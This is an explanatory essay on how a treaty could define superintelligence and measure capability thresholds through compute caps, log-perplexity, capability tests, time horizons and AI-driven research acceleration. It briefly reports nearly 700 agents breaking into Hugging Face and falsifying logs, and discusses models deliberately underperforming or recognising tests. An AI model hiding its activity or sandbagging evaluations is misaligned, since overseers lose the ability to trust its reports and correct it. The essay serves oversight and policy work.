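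Under the Hawley-Blumenthal definition, a superintelligence must meet three conditions, or be easy to modify so that it does. It must work autonomously for long stretches towards broad objectives, match or exceed human performance in most domains or tasks, and "potentially" have the capacity to alter itself in ways that could "plausibly" circumvent human control. A prosecutor could allege the third about almost any advanced system, and the developer would struggle to disprove it. The senators could use loose wording because no penalty depends on it. Their bill's duties and fines apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not they meet the definition.

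### Definitions based on power

Scher and colleagues at MIRI describe superintelligence in their introduction as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". They replace this description in their legal article, which covers any AI whose superhuman cognitive performance would let it plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

This wording names the danger directly and avoids any argument about how many domains there are. However, examiners can't test for that danger by letting a system try to cause it. They would have to infer whether the system could cause it from smaller tests, such as breaking into a mock power grid.

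Definitions based on power also vary in how much power they require. Under the British draft, a system needs only one of the listed ways of defeating the authorities, and circumventing the police is far easier than neutralising the army. ControlAI's separate kill-switch amendment requires a system to be able to compromise national security autonomously, escape human oversight and upend international stability, all three together. The summary that Sanders and Casar released in September counts "undermining the U.S. government" as one way of disempowering humanity, which a good disinformation campaign might be enough to do.

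Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes the British bill as defining superintelligence by its outcomes. But a system can qualify without having done any damage, so prosecutors would have to prove that it has a capacity it may never have used.

### Nine domains out of ten

Suppose a laboratory builds a system that is far better than the best experts in nine of the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues list. In the tenth, storing long-term memories, it is worse than those experts because it can't remember what it learned the day before.

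If a treaty covers only systems that exceed humans in all domains, a system that falls short in one of ten stays lawful however far the other nine improve. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AGI and finds that the models of 2025 fail any definition that requires matching humans across the full range of their abilities. The treaty would also give developers a reason to leave one weakness uncorrected.

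If the treaty covers systems that exceed humans in *most* domains, a system that leads in nine of ten domains and is weak only in memory is unlawful. So is one that leads in six and is hopeless in the other four. The result also depends on how negotiators divide mental abilities into domains. Hendrycks and colleagues break speed down into ten skills, including reading speed, reaction time and moving a mouse pointer. If the first system were weak in speed instead of memory, and negotiators counted those ten skills separately but left the other domains whole, it would lead in 9 of 19 domains, which is no longer most of them.

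An average score doesn't avoid the problem. If a system scores 100 per cent in nine domains and zero in the tenth, its ordinary average is 90 per cent. Its geometric average, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) shows how much the results for real models depend on which average is used. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system with a total of 90 per cent and no lasting memory would have a form of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing the score for each domain alongside the total.

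If the treaty covers systems *able to overpower humanity*, it would cover a system that forgets its plans every night only if the system could succeed despite forgetting. A campaign against a government might last for months, so the system could fail, but it might keep notes, as people with poor memories do. Examiners would need a theory of how such a campaign would unfold before they could classify the system.

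A test of power can also cover systems that fail both counts. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that an AI need only surpass people in "a few strategic domains" to be dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues give two examples that might arrive before AGI: an AI that can engineer and produce a pandemic pathogen, and one that can run sophisticated cyber campaigns against critical infrastructure. Neither would need to be good at unrelated tasks such as writing poetry. A ban that included them would answer the objection that a narrow treaty ignores lesser catastrophes, but it would no longer cover only superintelligence.

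### The cost of requiring every domain

Even a system that actually exceeded people at everything would often escape a treaty that required proof in every domain, because tests sometimes give wrong results.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes a formal version of such a test. It compares the AI with teams of experts on several families of tasks. For each family, the examiner divides the AI's average lead by the standard error, which measures how far chance could have affected that lead:

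m = (AI's average score − experts' average score) ÷ standard error

The paper suggests m should be at least 2. To reach the highest level, the AI must pass in every family and show that its self-improvement is speeding up.

Now suppose there are 20 families, and that each test correctly recognises a superior system 95 per cent of the time. With a pass mark of 2, this happens when the system's real lead is about 3.6 standard errors. If the tests are independent, the chance that a truly superintelligent system passes all of them is

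0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

It would therefore fail at least one test, and remain lawful, 64 per cent of the time.

Real tests may share flaws, such as a faulty set-up. A system that failed one test would then be more likely to fail others, and its chance of passing them all would lie somewhere between 36 and 95 per cent. But the chance of passing a single test may be lower than 95 per cent. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds that existing tests miss much of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

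Examiners could make each test more accurate, but each of the 20 tests would have to be right 99.7 per cent of the time to recognise the system 95 per cent of the time overall. Requiring fewer passes is easier. If 18 out of 20 were enough, the same system would count as superintelligent about 92 per cent of the time. That rule resembles Bostrom's "virtually all" but specifies a number. It would also be harder to evade, since a developer trying to keep a system outside the definition would have to arrange three failures instead of one.

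A statistical test doesn't settle how large the AI's lead should be, however. The standard error shrinks as the examiner adds tasks, so with enough tasks even a tiny lead is statistically significant. If the gap between the AI and the experts typically varies by 10 points from task to task, the AI needs a lead of 4 points to pass with 25 tasks, but only 1 point with 400. A treaty that meant "greatly exceeds" would have to state the size of the lead separately.

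Humans may also be the wrong standard. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) describes human intelligence as a collection of specialised abilities and finds no reason why the most capable machines should share them. It proposes measuring how quickly a system learns important new tasks instead. A checklist of human abilities is a weak basis for a treaty because it gives a dozen everyday skills the same weight as the one or two that could be used to bring down a government.

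### GPT-6 Astra as a test case

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how uneven a real system's abilities can be. In September 2026 it scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Few mathematicians could approach that score across so many fields. The same month, the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results on a set of game-like puzzles that come without instructions. People can solve every puzzle in the set, while Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the foundation's standard set-up.

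If the definition required superiority in every domain, that second result would be enough to keep Astra lawful, provided the treaty counted working out an unfamiliar game as a domain. "Most domains" is harder to apply because there is no official list of domains, so each side in a dispute would use its own. Axios reported that OpenAI's president thought the model might already qualify as AGI, while the ARC Prize Foundation made no such claim.

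A definition based on power would depend on different evidence. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, the first of its models to reach that level. The British draft requires only serious damage to national security, achieved by getting round the authorities. A prosecutor could argue that a model with critical hacking ability meets that test, even though the rating doesn't show that Astra could overpower a state. The power-based definition looks the most clearly aimed at human extinction, but it might be the first to cover a product already on the market.

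### A model, its tools or many agents

On the same day, the ARC Prize Foundation also gave Astra a score of 99.9 per cent on the same puzzles. The model was unchanged, but this score was achieved with software designed by OpenAI that managed what information the model kept in view as it worked.

Whether Astra falls short of people at these puzzles therefore depends on whether the treaty regulates the model alone or the model with its tools. Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of counting the tools because developers use very long inputs and search engines to make up for models' lack of lasting memory, which creates a "brittle illusion of general capability" that breaks down on work lasting days or weeks. That is a good reason for scientists to test the model alone, but a treaty's drafters have a better reason to include the tools, because an attack does the same damage whether the attacker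 remembered its plan or looked it up.

If tools count, though, a lawful model can become unlawful after training. A developer might publish a system that is below the limit, and a stranger might then write software that pushes it over the limit. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill partly covers this case by including AI that somebody can "easily" modify to meet the definition, but it leaves a court to decide what is easy. Help from people raises a similar question. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the ten-domain definition doesn't specify whether a system qualifies if somebody has to prompt it.

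The unit that a legal definition covers could also be larger than one model. The broadcaster VOA reports that nearly 700 agents broke into Hugging Face in July and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Bostrom recognised in 2014 that superintelligence could be *collective*, made up of many lesser minds, and distinguished this from superintelligence that thinks faster than people and superintelligence that thinks better. Genewein and colleagues treat large groups of agents as one of four routes to superintelligence. They also estimate that the effective computing power available for AI, including gains from better algorithms, grows about tenfold each year. After ten more years at that rate, developers could in principle run more copies of each AI at work today than there are people.

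The drafts do little to settle whether a group of cooperating agents counts as one system. The American bill defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool", which seems to mean a single item. ControlAI's draft refers to "a system" that adapts its behaviour, and Scher and colleagues' draft refers to a computational system. A court could read either phrase as covering 700 cooperating agents together or each one separately. The ambiguity in ControlAI's draft is surprising, since Miotti describes superintelligence as swarms.

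MIRI has already solved a similar problem for hardware. Under the annotated treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are linked by a fast enough connection, or are "networked to perform workloads together". Drafters could likewise count agents as one system when they work together on a task. They would then have to compare that system with an organisation rather than an individual expert.

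That would close the gap in the definition but not in enforcement. If agents from three companies combined into a dangerous system, no company would have trained that system, and an inspector who examined every training run would find nothing unlawful. Inspectors would have to monitor how people use the models.

### What the White House means by the word

Trump's order that the White House call AI "superintelligence" also matters to treaty drafters, because the usage has spread to diplomacy. After September's summit, the White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to call AI "super intelligence" or "SI" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Journalists have begun to adopt the term too. VOA tells readers that super intelligence is what people commonly call AI, and describes Hugging Face as an "SI platform".

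Beijing hasn't adopted the term. China's statement calls the new body the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). If a later treaty banned "superintelligence" without defining it, a state that wanted to escape the ban could argue that the parties couldn't have meant to ban all AI and hadn't agreed on any other meaning of the word.

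A definitions article would prevent this, because under international law a treaty term takes a special meaning if the parties intended one. Drafters could also avoid the word and refer to "covered systems", and each government could then describe the treaty at home as it liked.

### How treaties define what they ban

Arms control treaties have used at least three ways of identifying what they prohibit, and none would transfer to AI unchanged.

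The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 doesn't define "nuclear weapon". It defines a nuclear-weapon *state* as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and otherwise relies on governments to recognize a nuclear weapon. The treaty also covers "other nuclear explosive devices", so a government can't evade it by claiming that its bomb is for civil engineering. Inspectors account for nuclear material rather than look for finished weapons, and they treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough to make a bomb.

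Governments signed that treaty after seeing nuclear explosions, but nobody has observed a superintelligent system. If a treaty left the term undefined, the first serious dispute would be about the first system that might qualify, when the state that owned it had the most to lose. Accounting for materials could carry over more easily, by tracking chips and computing power instead of plutonium.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 defines chemical weapons by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted use and its type and quantity fit that use. Chlorine purifies water and appears on none of the convention's lists, but a state that fills a shell with it has made a chemical weapon. Inspectors use the lists, which are in an annex, to determine which chemicals to monitor most closely. In 2019, after the Novichok poisonings in Salisbury, member states added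 the Novichok family of nerve agents to the annex. They didn't have to change the definition because it already covered Novichok.

The purpose test would be a mistake in an AI treaty. A tank of chlorine does nothing by itself, so its danger depends largely on what its owner intends. A superintelligence that escaped control could be just as dangerous even if its makers had built it for medicine. The exemption for verified alignment resembles a purpose test, but it concerns what the system will do rather than what its owner wants. An inspector can judge whether a paint factory would need ten tonnes of a chemical, but has no comparable way to check alignment.

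Combining a lasting definition with a changeable annex is much more promising. The definition would cover systems that nobody had foreseen, and the annex would give inspectors something to measure. ControlAI's list of precursor skills and MIRI's training limits both work this way, since each can change while the ban stays the same.

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is the closest precedent for banning something early, since states agreed to it before any army had used such weapons in war. It prohibits the use of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, which it defines as eyesight worse than 20/200 on the Snellen eye chart. States can therefore define a weapon by its effect, and set a numerical threshold for that effect, before anyone has suffered it in battle.

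Negotiators could define blinding laser weapons because prototypes existed and eye doctors had used Snellen's chart since the 1860s. No test of AI ability is as widely trusted. An AI treaty would also have to drop the words "specifically designed", which exclude lasers that blind people incidentally, because developers might create a superintelligence without designing one.

A treaty article that combined the usable parts might read as follows:

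1. No party shall develop or permit an AI system able to overpower human authorities, whatever its purpose.
2. One or more models, together with the tools and copies available to them, form a single system when they act together.
3. An annex sets measurable limits, which the parties may revise without amending this article.
4. A system that exceeds those limits without authorisation is presumed to fall under paragraph 1.

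"Smarter than humans in every domain" appears nowhere in it. The phrase describes what the parties fear well enough for a preamble, but as a legal rule it would exempt Astra for failing at puzzles, and even a true superintelligence that failed one test by chance. The treaty's effect would depend almost entirely on the annex. A weak annex would leave paragraph 1 as a statement of principle, and a strict one could turn the treaty into something like MIRI's halt. Governments could list limits on training compute immediately, but limits on ability would have to wait for a test that rival states trusted.

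## Whether the threshold can be measured before it is crossed

An annex of measurable limits works only if inspectors can take the measurement while there is still time to stop. MIRI warns that tests on a finished model may come too late.

The measurement must come early enough for governments to act on it. If two states need three weeks to agree to stop a training run, a measurement that arrives two weeks before the model crosses the threshold is too late, however accurate it is.

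Checks at public release come last, because companies use new models internally first. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, by October 2026 Anthropic had trained three models that it had not released, and had finished the first in July. The evaluators at METR prefer to assess a whole company at regular intervals. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) calls this much more promising for evaluating misalignment risks than examining a single model at release.

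Negotiators could choose among four measures.

| Measure | What it measures | When it is available | Who can check it | How a developer could stay under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The size of the run | Before training | Anyone who can inspect the chips | Find better algorithms, or spend the compute on running the model |
| Log-perplexity | How well the model predicts a chosen text | During training, with forecasts earlier | Anyone who can run the model on that text | Train less on that kind of text, or improve the model afterwards |
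| Capability tests | Performance on chosen tasks | Late in training, or after it | Anyone with access to the model and its tools | Test with weak tools or a small budget |
| AI's share of AI research | How far AI does or speeds up its own development | At any time, for a whole company | People with access to the company's records | Reclassify the work, or withhold the data |

### Training compute

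An official can work out the compute of a planned run on paper. For the usual designs it is about six operations for each parameter in use (a parameter is one of the adjustable numbers in a model) multiplied by the number of tokens in the training text (a token is a word or part of one). Microsoft's MAI Base 2 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 80 billion at a time, according to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2*. A model with 80 billion active parameters would reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP after

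10²⁴ ÷ (6 × 80 billion) ≈ 2.1 trillion tokens.

Training compute is the only measure that can be estimated before a model exists and that also gives foreign inspectors something physical to examine. A developer has to obtain the chips and text before training starts, and the chips take up space and draw power.

The drawback is that better algorithms weaken any fixed cap, and nobody is sure how fast. Suppose the parties adopt the 10²⁴ cap to keep out any model as capable as GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 20 times as much. If developers need *r* times less compute each year for the same result, a lawful run can match that model after

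log 20 ÷ log *r* years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until a lawful run matches the model | Cap needed after one year to keep the same margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.7 years | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 6 times | 1.7 years | 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 16 times | 1.1 years | 6.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| 60 times | 0.7 years | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP |

MIRI's draft uses the lowest rate, which matches a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues. They studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months. Their range was 5 to 14 months, or a yearly gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times. Ho and other colleagues later estimated a yearly gain of about six times. The two highest rates come from an analysis that Aaron Scher, the draft's first author, published in December 2025. He looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and got a yearly gain of 16 or 60 times,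 depending on how he averaged the same data. He warned that the analysis was quick and might contain major mistakes.

These rates also measure different things. Ho's first estimate covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, while Scher's also includes everything developers do to a model afterwards. Scher measured how little compute a later developer needs to match an existing ability, which is easier than reaching a new one. A treaty that restricted research might slow all of these gains. Drafters should still plan for the faster rates, because they can raise a cap that proves too strict but can't recall a model built under one that was too loose.

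Developers working at the same time can also differ widely in efficiency. Microsoft claims that pretraining MAI Base 2 was 4 to 12 times more efficient than pretraining a rival model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. No one outside Microsoft has confirmed this. If it is right, and DeepSeek's efficiency triples each year, DeepSeek would need between one and a little over two years to match what Microsoft could train now under the same compute cap.

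Compute is a poor warning sign for the same reason. METR's investigators were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the recent acceleration at Anthropic. An agency that watched only the size of Anthropic's training runs would have noticed nothing unusual. A compute cap would still have constrained the company, because its runs were large anyway, but the agency would not have known that it needed to lower the cap.

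A training cap also doesn't count the compute that a model uses while answering. Models now often write out long chains of reasoning before they reply, and they do better on hard problems when they can write more. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with 80 billion active parameters would use 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to write a million tokens of reasoning. It could do that six million times before using as much compute as the cap allows for training.

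### Log-perplexity

In a post OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring how well a model predicts text. Developers would agree on limits based partly on that measurement and would not cross them until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

The test is simple. A model reads a text it has never seen and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The examiner then looks up the probability it gave to the token that did come next. Over *N* tokens, with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

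log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N.

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. The natural logarithms of these are −0.69, −1.39, −0.22 and −0.92, which add up to −3.22. The log-perplexity is therefore 3.22 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.80, whereas a perfect predictor's would be zero. Perplexity is e^0.80, or about 2.2, so the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens each time.

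Pachocki gave figures for OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code, which OpenAI keeps out of training. The percentages below assume natural logarithms, as in the formula.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
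| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| Expected in future | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Further "transformative capabilities", which he can't name |

One strength of this score as a treaty measure is that developers can read it throughout a run and can often forecast it before the run begins. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final score on OpenAI's internal code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. An agency could require such a forecast with every application and stop any run that did better than its forecast.

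The score also reflects better algorithms, which a compute cap misses. In a comment reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus wrote in a personal capacity that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Tenobrus therefore considered perplexity "directionally much better than just compute", but wasn't sure it was exactly the right measure. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called perplexity a natural quantity to build limits around.

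But an inspector can't tell from a forecast of the score what the model will do. The typical probability in the table rises by only about three percentage points between the model that began solving open problems and the range where Pachocki expects the next transformation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, wrote of OpenAI's graph that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". Pachocki largely agrees. He writes that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, and he lists four weaknesses of the score, one of which is that it is far removed from any task people care about.

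Mowshowitz doubts that the link between perplexity and mathematical skill is causal, because both have improved over time along with nearly everything else about AI models. Veličković (2026), of Google DeepMind, argues that developers should not trust perplexity blindly when choosing between models, because the one with the lower, and so better, score isn't always more accurate. A small difference in perplexity between two models is therefore weak grounds for banning one of them.

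### Comparing scores between developers

Another weakness Pachocki lists is that developers train on different data and test on different texts. They also divide text into tokens differently, and this alone changes the score. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, so that the negative logarithms of their token probabilities add up to 200 for each. If the first model splits the text into 250 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.80. If the second splits it into 200 longer tokens, its log-perplexity is 1.00. A rule against models with a log-perplexity below 0.90 would ban only the first.

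Developers can correct for this by dividing by the length of the text in bytes instead of tokens, which gives both models about 0.29 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested this unit when he published his company's score. Microsoft's MAI Base 2 scored 0.819 on OpenAI's code, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are directly comparable because Microsoft uses the same tokens and OpenAI let it use the test, but Suleyman called that a special case. OpenAI's own series may not be consistent either, since the company changed how it splits text after GPT-4, and some readers worry that the graph doesn't correct for the change. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks that unlikely but notes that the sample of code is small.

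Even with a different unit, the parties would still have to choose which text the models should predict. OpenAI's private code would be unsuitable for a treaty, because Chinese inspectors could not examine it and American rivals would not accept it. Pachocki warns that skill at predicting code is a poor measure of the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. The parties would need a new text on many subjects that no developer had seen.

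Inspectors would also have to guard against developers deliberately making their models do worse on the test, which researchers seldom have to think about. A developer normally wants the lowest possible score, but under a treaty limit it would want a high one, and a model can easily be made worse at a test. The developer could leave most code out of the training data, so that the model predicted code poorly while becoming highly capable in biology. It could also train the model briefly to mispredict the test text, then undo the change after the inspectors left. Inspectors could keep the text secret until the day of the test, test several subjects, and ask why a model had done worse than expected for its compute.

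### Progress that the score misses

The third weakness on Pachocki's list is that perplexity doesn't reflect what happens after pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning has made models far more capable without lowering their perplexity at all.

By Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's own graph, pretraining scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. OpenAI's progress over that time came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models. On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1 in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 that December. An agency that relied on perplexity would have seen almost none of that gain. Pretraining began to improve quickly again in 2026, so perplexity would have been a better guide this year than last.

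A remaining weakness in Pachocki's approach is that nobody knows the lowest possible score. Some text is unpredictable even in principle, so no model can reach zero. If the lowest possible score on OpenAI's code were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38 per cent of the avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same step would remove 13 per cent. Pachocki expects that close to the minimum, smaller improvements in the score will bring larger leaps in intelligence. If so, the score would appear to level off while the danger was growing fastest.

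Like OpenAI's later statement, Pachocki's proposal sets no first limit, and it gives no date for one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. His example of a milestone is a more advanced way to monitor models' reasoning, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that he doesn't explain how anyone would measure the milestone or who would verify it. OpenAI has since called perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and promised to keep publishing its progress, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

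Anthropic had published no equivalent figures when Mowshowitz wrote. He thinks American securities law may prevent it from publishing them until 14 December, when the quiet period after its share offering ends. A treaty could make disclosure compulsory, but setting a limit would still require some evidence that models above it were dangerous and models below it were not. The only limit that present evidence supports is the best score developers have already reached and examined.

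### Testing what a model can do

Tests of ability come closest to measuring what the treaty covers. Examiners can test the partly trained copies that developers save during a training run, although these may lack the later training that brings out their abilities.

A test score is difficult to use as a threshold because it depends on the software around the model. If an annex had set the limit at 80 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, GPT-6 Astra would have been lawful with the ARC Prize Foundation's standard software, where it scored 62.7 per cent, but unlawful with OpenAI's, where it scored 99.9 per cent on the same day.

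The foundation treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing developers, but a treaty that counted a model's tools would use the higher one. Examiners can never be sure they have found the best set-up. A model that scores above 80 per cent has the ability, but one that falls short may have it too, and somebody with better software might bring it out soon afterwards.

The computing budget for a test matters as much as the software. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has asked "at what inference budget should safety evaluations be run", since a model may do better when it can use more computing to answer. In *OpenAI Learns to Limbo*, mtslive thinks that GPT-5.6 Sol was far from its best in one set of published results, and that with more tokens it would have matched or beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5. The post discusses a suspicion that developers hold down such results on purpose, to make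 a model seem harmless enough to release. A treaty would have to set the budget for tests, and it should match what an attacker could afford, which is a great deal if the attacker is a government.

### Where the tests run out

METR tries to measure AI ability in a unit that anyone can understand. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model succeeds at half of the time. A treaty could set its limit at a time horizon of, say, one month.

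A model's measured time horizon depends on the success rate required. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. A one-hour limit would have banned the model at the 50 per cent rate and allowed it at the 80 per cent rate. The longer estimate was also imprecise. The upper end of METR's range was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to noise from too little test data.

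METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a level Mythos Preview had already reached in METR's spring 2026 evaluation. METR could add longer tasks, but someone has to write and check each one and pay skilled people to do it for comparison. A set of month-long tasks would take months to build, and models would keep improving in the meantime.

foxphilip, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, argues that this matters less than it seems, because policymakers should watch how fast the horizon grows rather than its exact value. The growth rate is uncertain too, however. METR at first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. When it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, it found much faster growth since 2024, according to *METR Time Horizons*. foxphilip puts the recent doubling time at around 3.5 months. Suppose a treaty banned models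 that could do a year of skilled work, or about 2,000 hours. From 16 hours that is seven doublings, which would take two years at the faster rate and four at the slower. A government that wanted to continue could cite the second figure, and no test could prove it wrong in time.

Combining many tests reduces the noise but does not remove it. GPT-5.3 Codex, from February 2026, scored 156.2 on Epoch's index, with a range from 153.7 to 159.7. That range is about as wide as the frontier's rise over the previous six months. If a limit had been set at 157, the index could not have shown whether the model was above or below it.

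Such scores also can't show how far a model is from a limit, which is what an inspector most needs to know when deciding whether the next training run is safe. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* accepts that they can roughly rank models and show whether one has reached a milestone. But a test usually mixes different kinds of tasks, so a model that scores 50 per cent isn't necessarily halfway to superhuman skill. The last few tasks may be slightly or vastly harder than the rest.

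Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, suggests starting from the danger instead. He defines a "tripwire" as an AI ability that would call for strong precautions, and pairs it with a "limit eval", the hardest test that examiners could run in principle. For biological weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making such a weapon. Because limit evals are expensive, examiners would usually run cheaper tests instead, designed so that a model that failed them would almost certainly fail the limit eval too.

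This works well as long as models fail the tests that are easy to run. Once they pass, only the resource-intensive test is left, and it is hard to think of one for superintelligence. Examiners would need tasks that no group of people could do but whose results people could check. Open problems in mathematics qualify, because checking a proof is usually easier than finding it. But the only full test of whether a system could overpower a government is for it to do so.

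A model might also do badly on a test on purpose. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising tests as their scores improve, so failing a test may be weaker evidence of inability in the next model than in the current one.

### The share of AI research that AI does

The last candidate is the share of a company's research done by AI, which is a measure of the process rather than the model. A treaty could require a halt, or at least closer inspection, when that share exceeds a set limit, because automated research could leave governments little time to react.

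The share is a poor guide to speed, though. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *k* times faster and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole project speeds up by

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ k).

Suppose a company uses AI to do some of its work 12 times faster. If AI speeds up 55 per cent of the work, the company moves about twice as fast overall. At 90 per cent it moves 5.7 times as fast, and at 100 per cent, 12 times. The last tenth of the work adds more speed than the first nine-tenths because, until then, the company still has to wait for people to do their share. A limit set at 90 per cent would therefore leave little time to respond.

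METR's report on Anthropic is the best evidence of how such a measure would perform in practice. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its investigators studied internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. They estimated that progress on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they widened the range to between 1.3 and 3 to allow for other uncertainties. They attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI but said that figure was also very uncertain.

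If a treaty required a halt when AI had doubled the pace of research, METR's estimate could not have settled whether Anthropic had to stop. The index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look fast by comparison. Further automation could also mean that the figure is too low. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a far higher estimate, saying the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do.

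Outsiders could not have seen the acceleration clearly. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that someone looking only at published models could reasonably have said the pace hadn't changed, except for one jump at Mythos. The results for unreleased models made that hard to maintain. The acceleration surprised even informed observers such as Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

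Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful to its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. But he says in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes of the acceleration would have shown other developers how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, and it would be stronger between rival states, because the inspectors best able to interpret this measure would also learn how to speed up their own country's research.

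A company's reports on itself are not enough alone to show whether it has crossed the threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its current models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report and did not think it adequately supported that conclusion. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. After reading METR's November report, Cotra said it looked as though the company had already crossed that threshold.

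METR's investigation took 11 weeks and described a situation that had been developing for a year. Such an investigation is too slow and imprecise for a rule that makes a particular training run illegal. Governments could still learn from it that they had less time than they thought and should inspect more often.

### Using the measures together

Each measure can make up for part of what another misses. A treaty might use them in this order:

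1. A developer declares the compute of a planned run and forecasts its log-perplexity. Above a set size, it needs permission.
2. During the run, inspectors compare the score with the forecast. If the model starts to predict text better than any model they have already examined, the run pauses.
3. While it is paused, examiners test the model with the best tools and the largest budget they can arrange. They repeat the tests after later training, which the score doesn't reflect.
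4. Evaluators inside each company track how fast AI is speeding up research, and the agency inspects more often as the pace increases.

The score would also help the agency keep its compute cap up to date. If developers matched last year's score with a sixteenth of the compute, the agency would know how far to lower the cap. It would no longer have to choose between published estimates of the yearly efficiency gain, which range from 3-fold to 60-fold. It would still have to adjust separately for gains made after pretraining.

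Different measures in such a system would have shown progress at different times. During 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's perplexity scores hardly changed, but capability tests showed rapid progress from reasoning models. In 2026, the scores started to fall quickly and METR found that AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, just as METR's time-horizon tests were reaching the limit of what they could measure.

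Together, the measures could show that a training run is larger than any the parties have allowed, that a model predicts text better than any they have examined, or that it can do something no earlier model could. Any one of these would show that a developer was going beyond the systems the parties had experience with, and inspectors could often know this before the run had finished.

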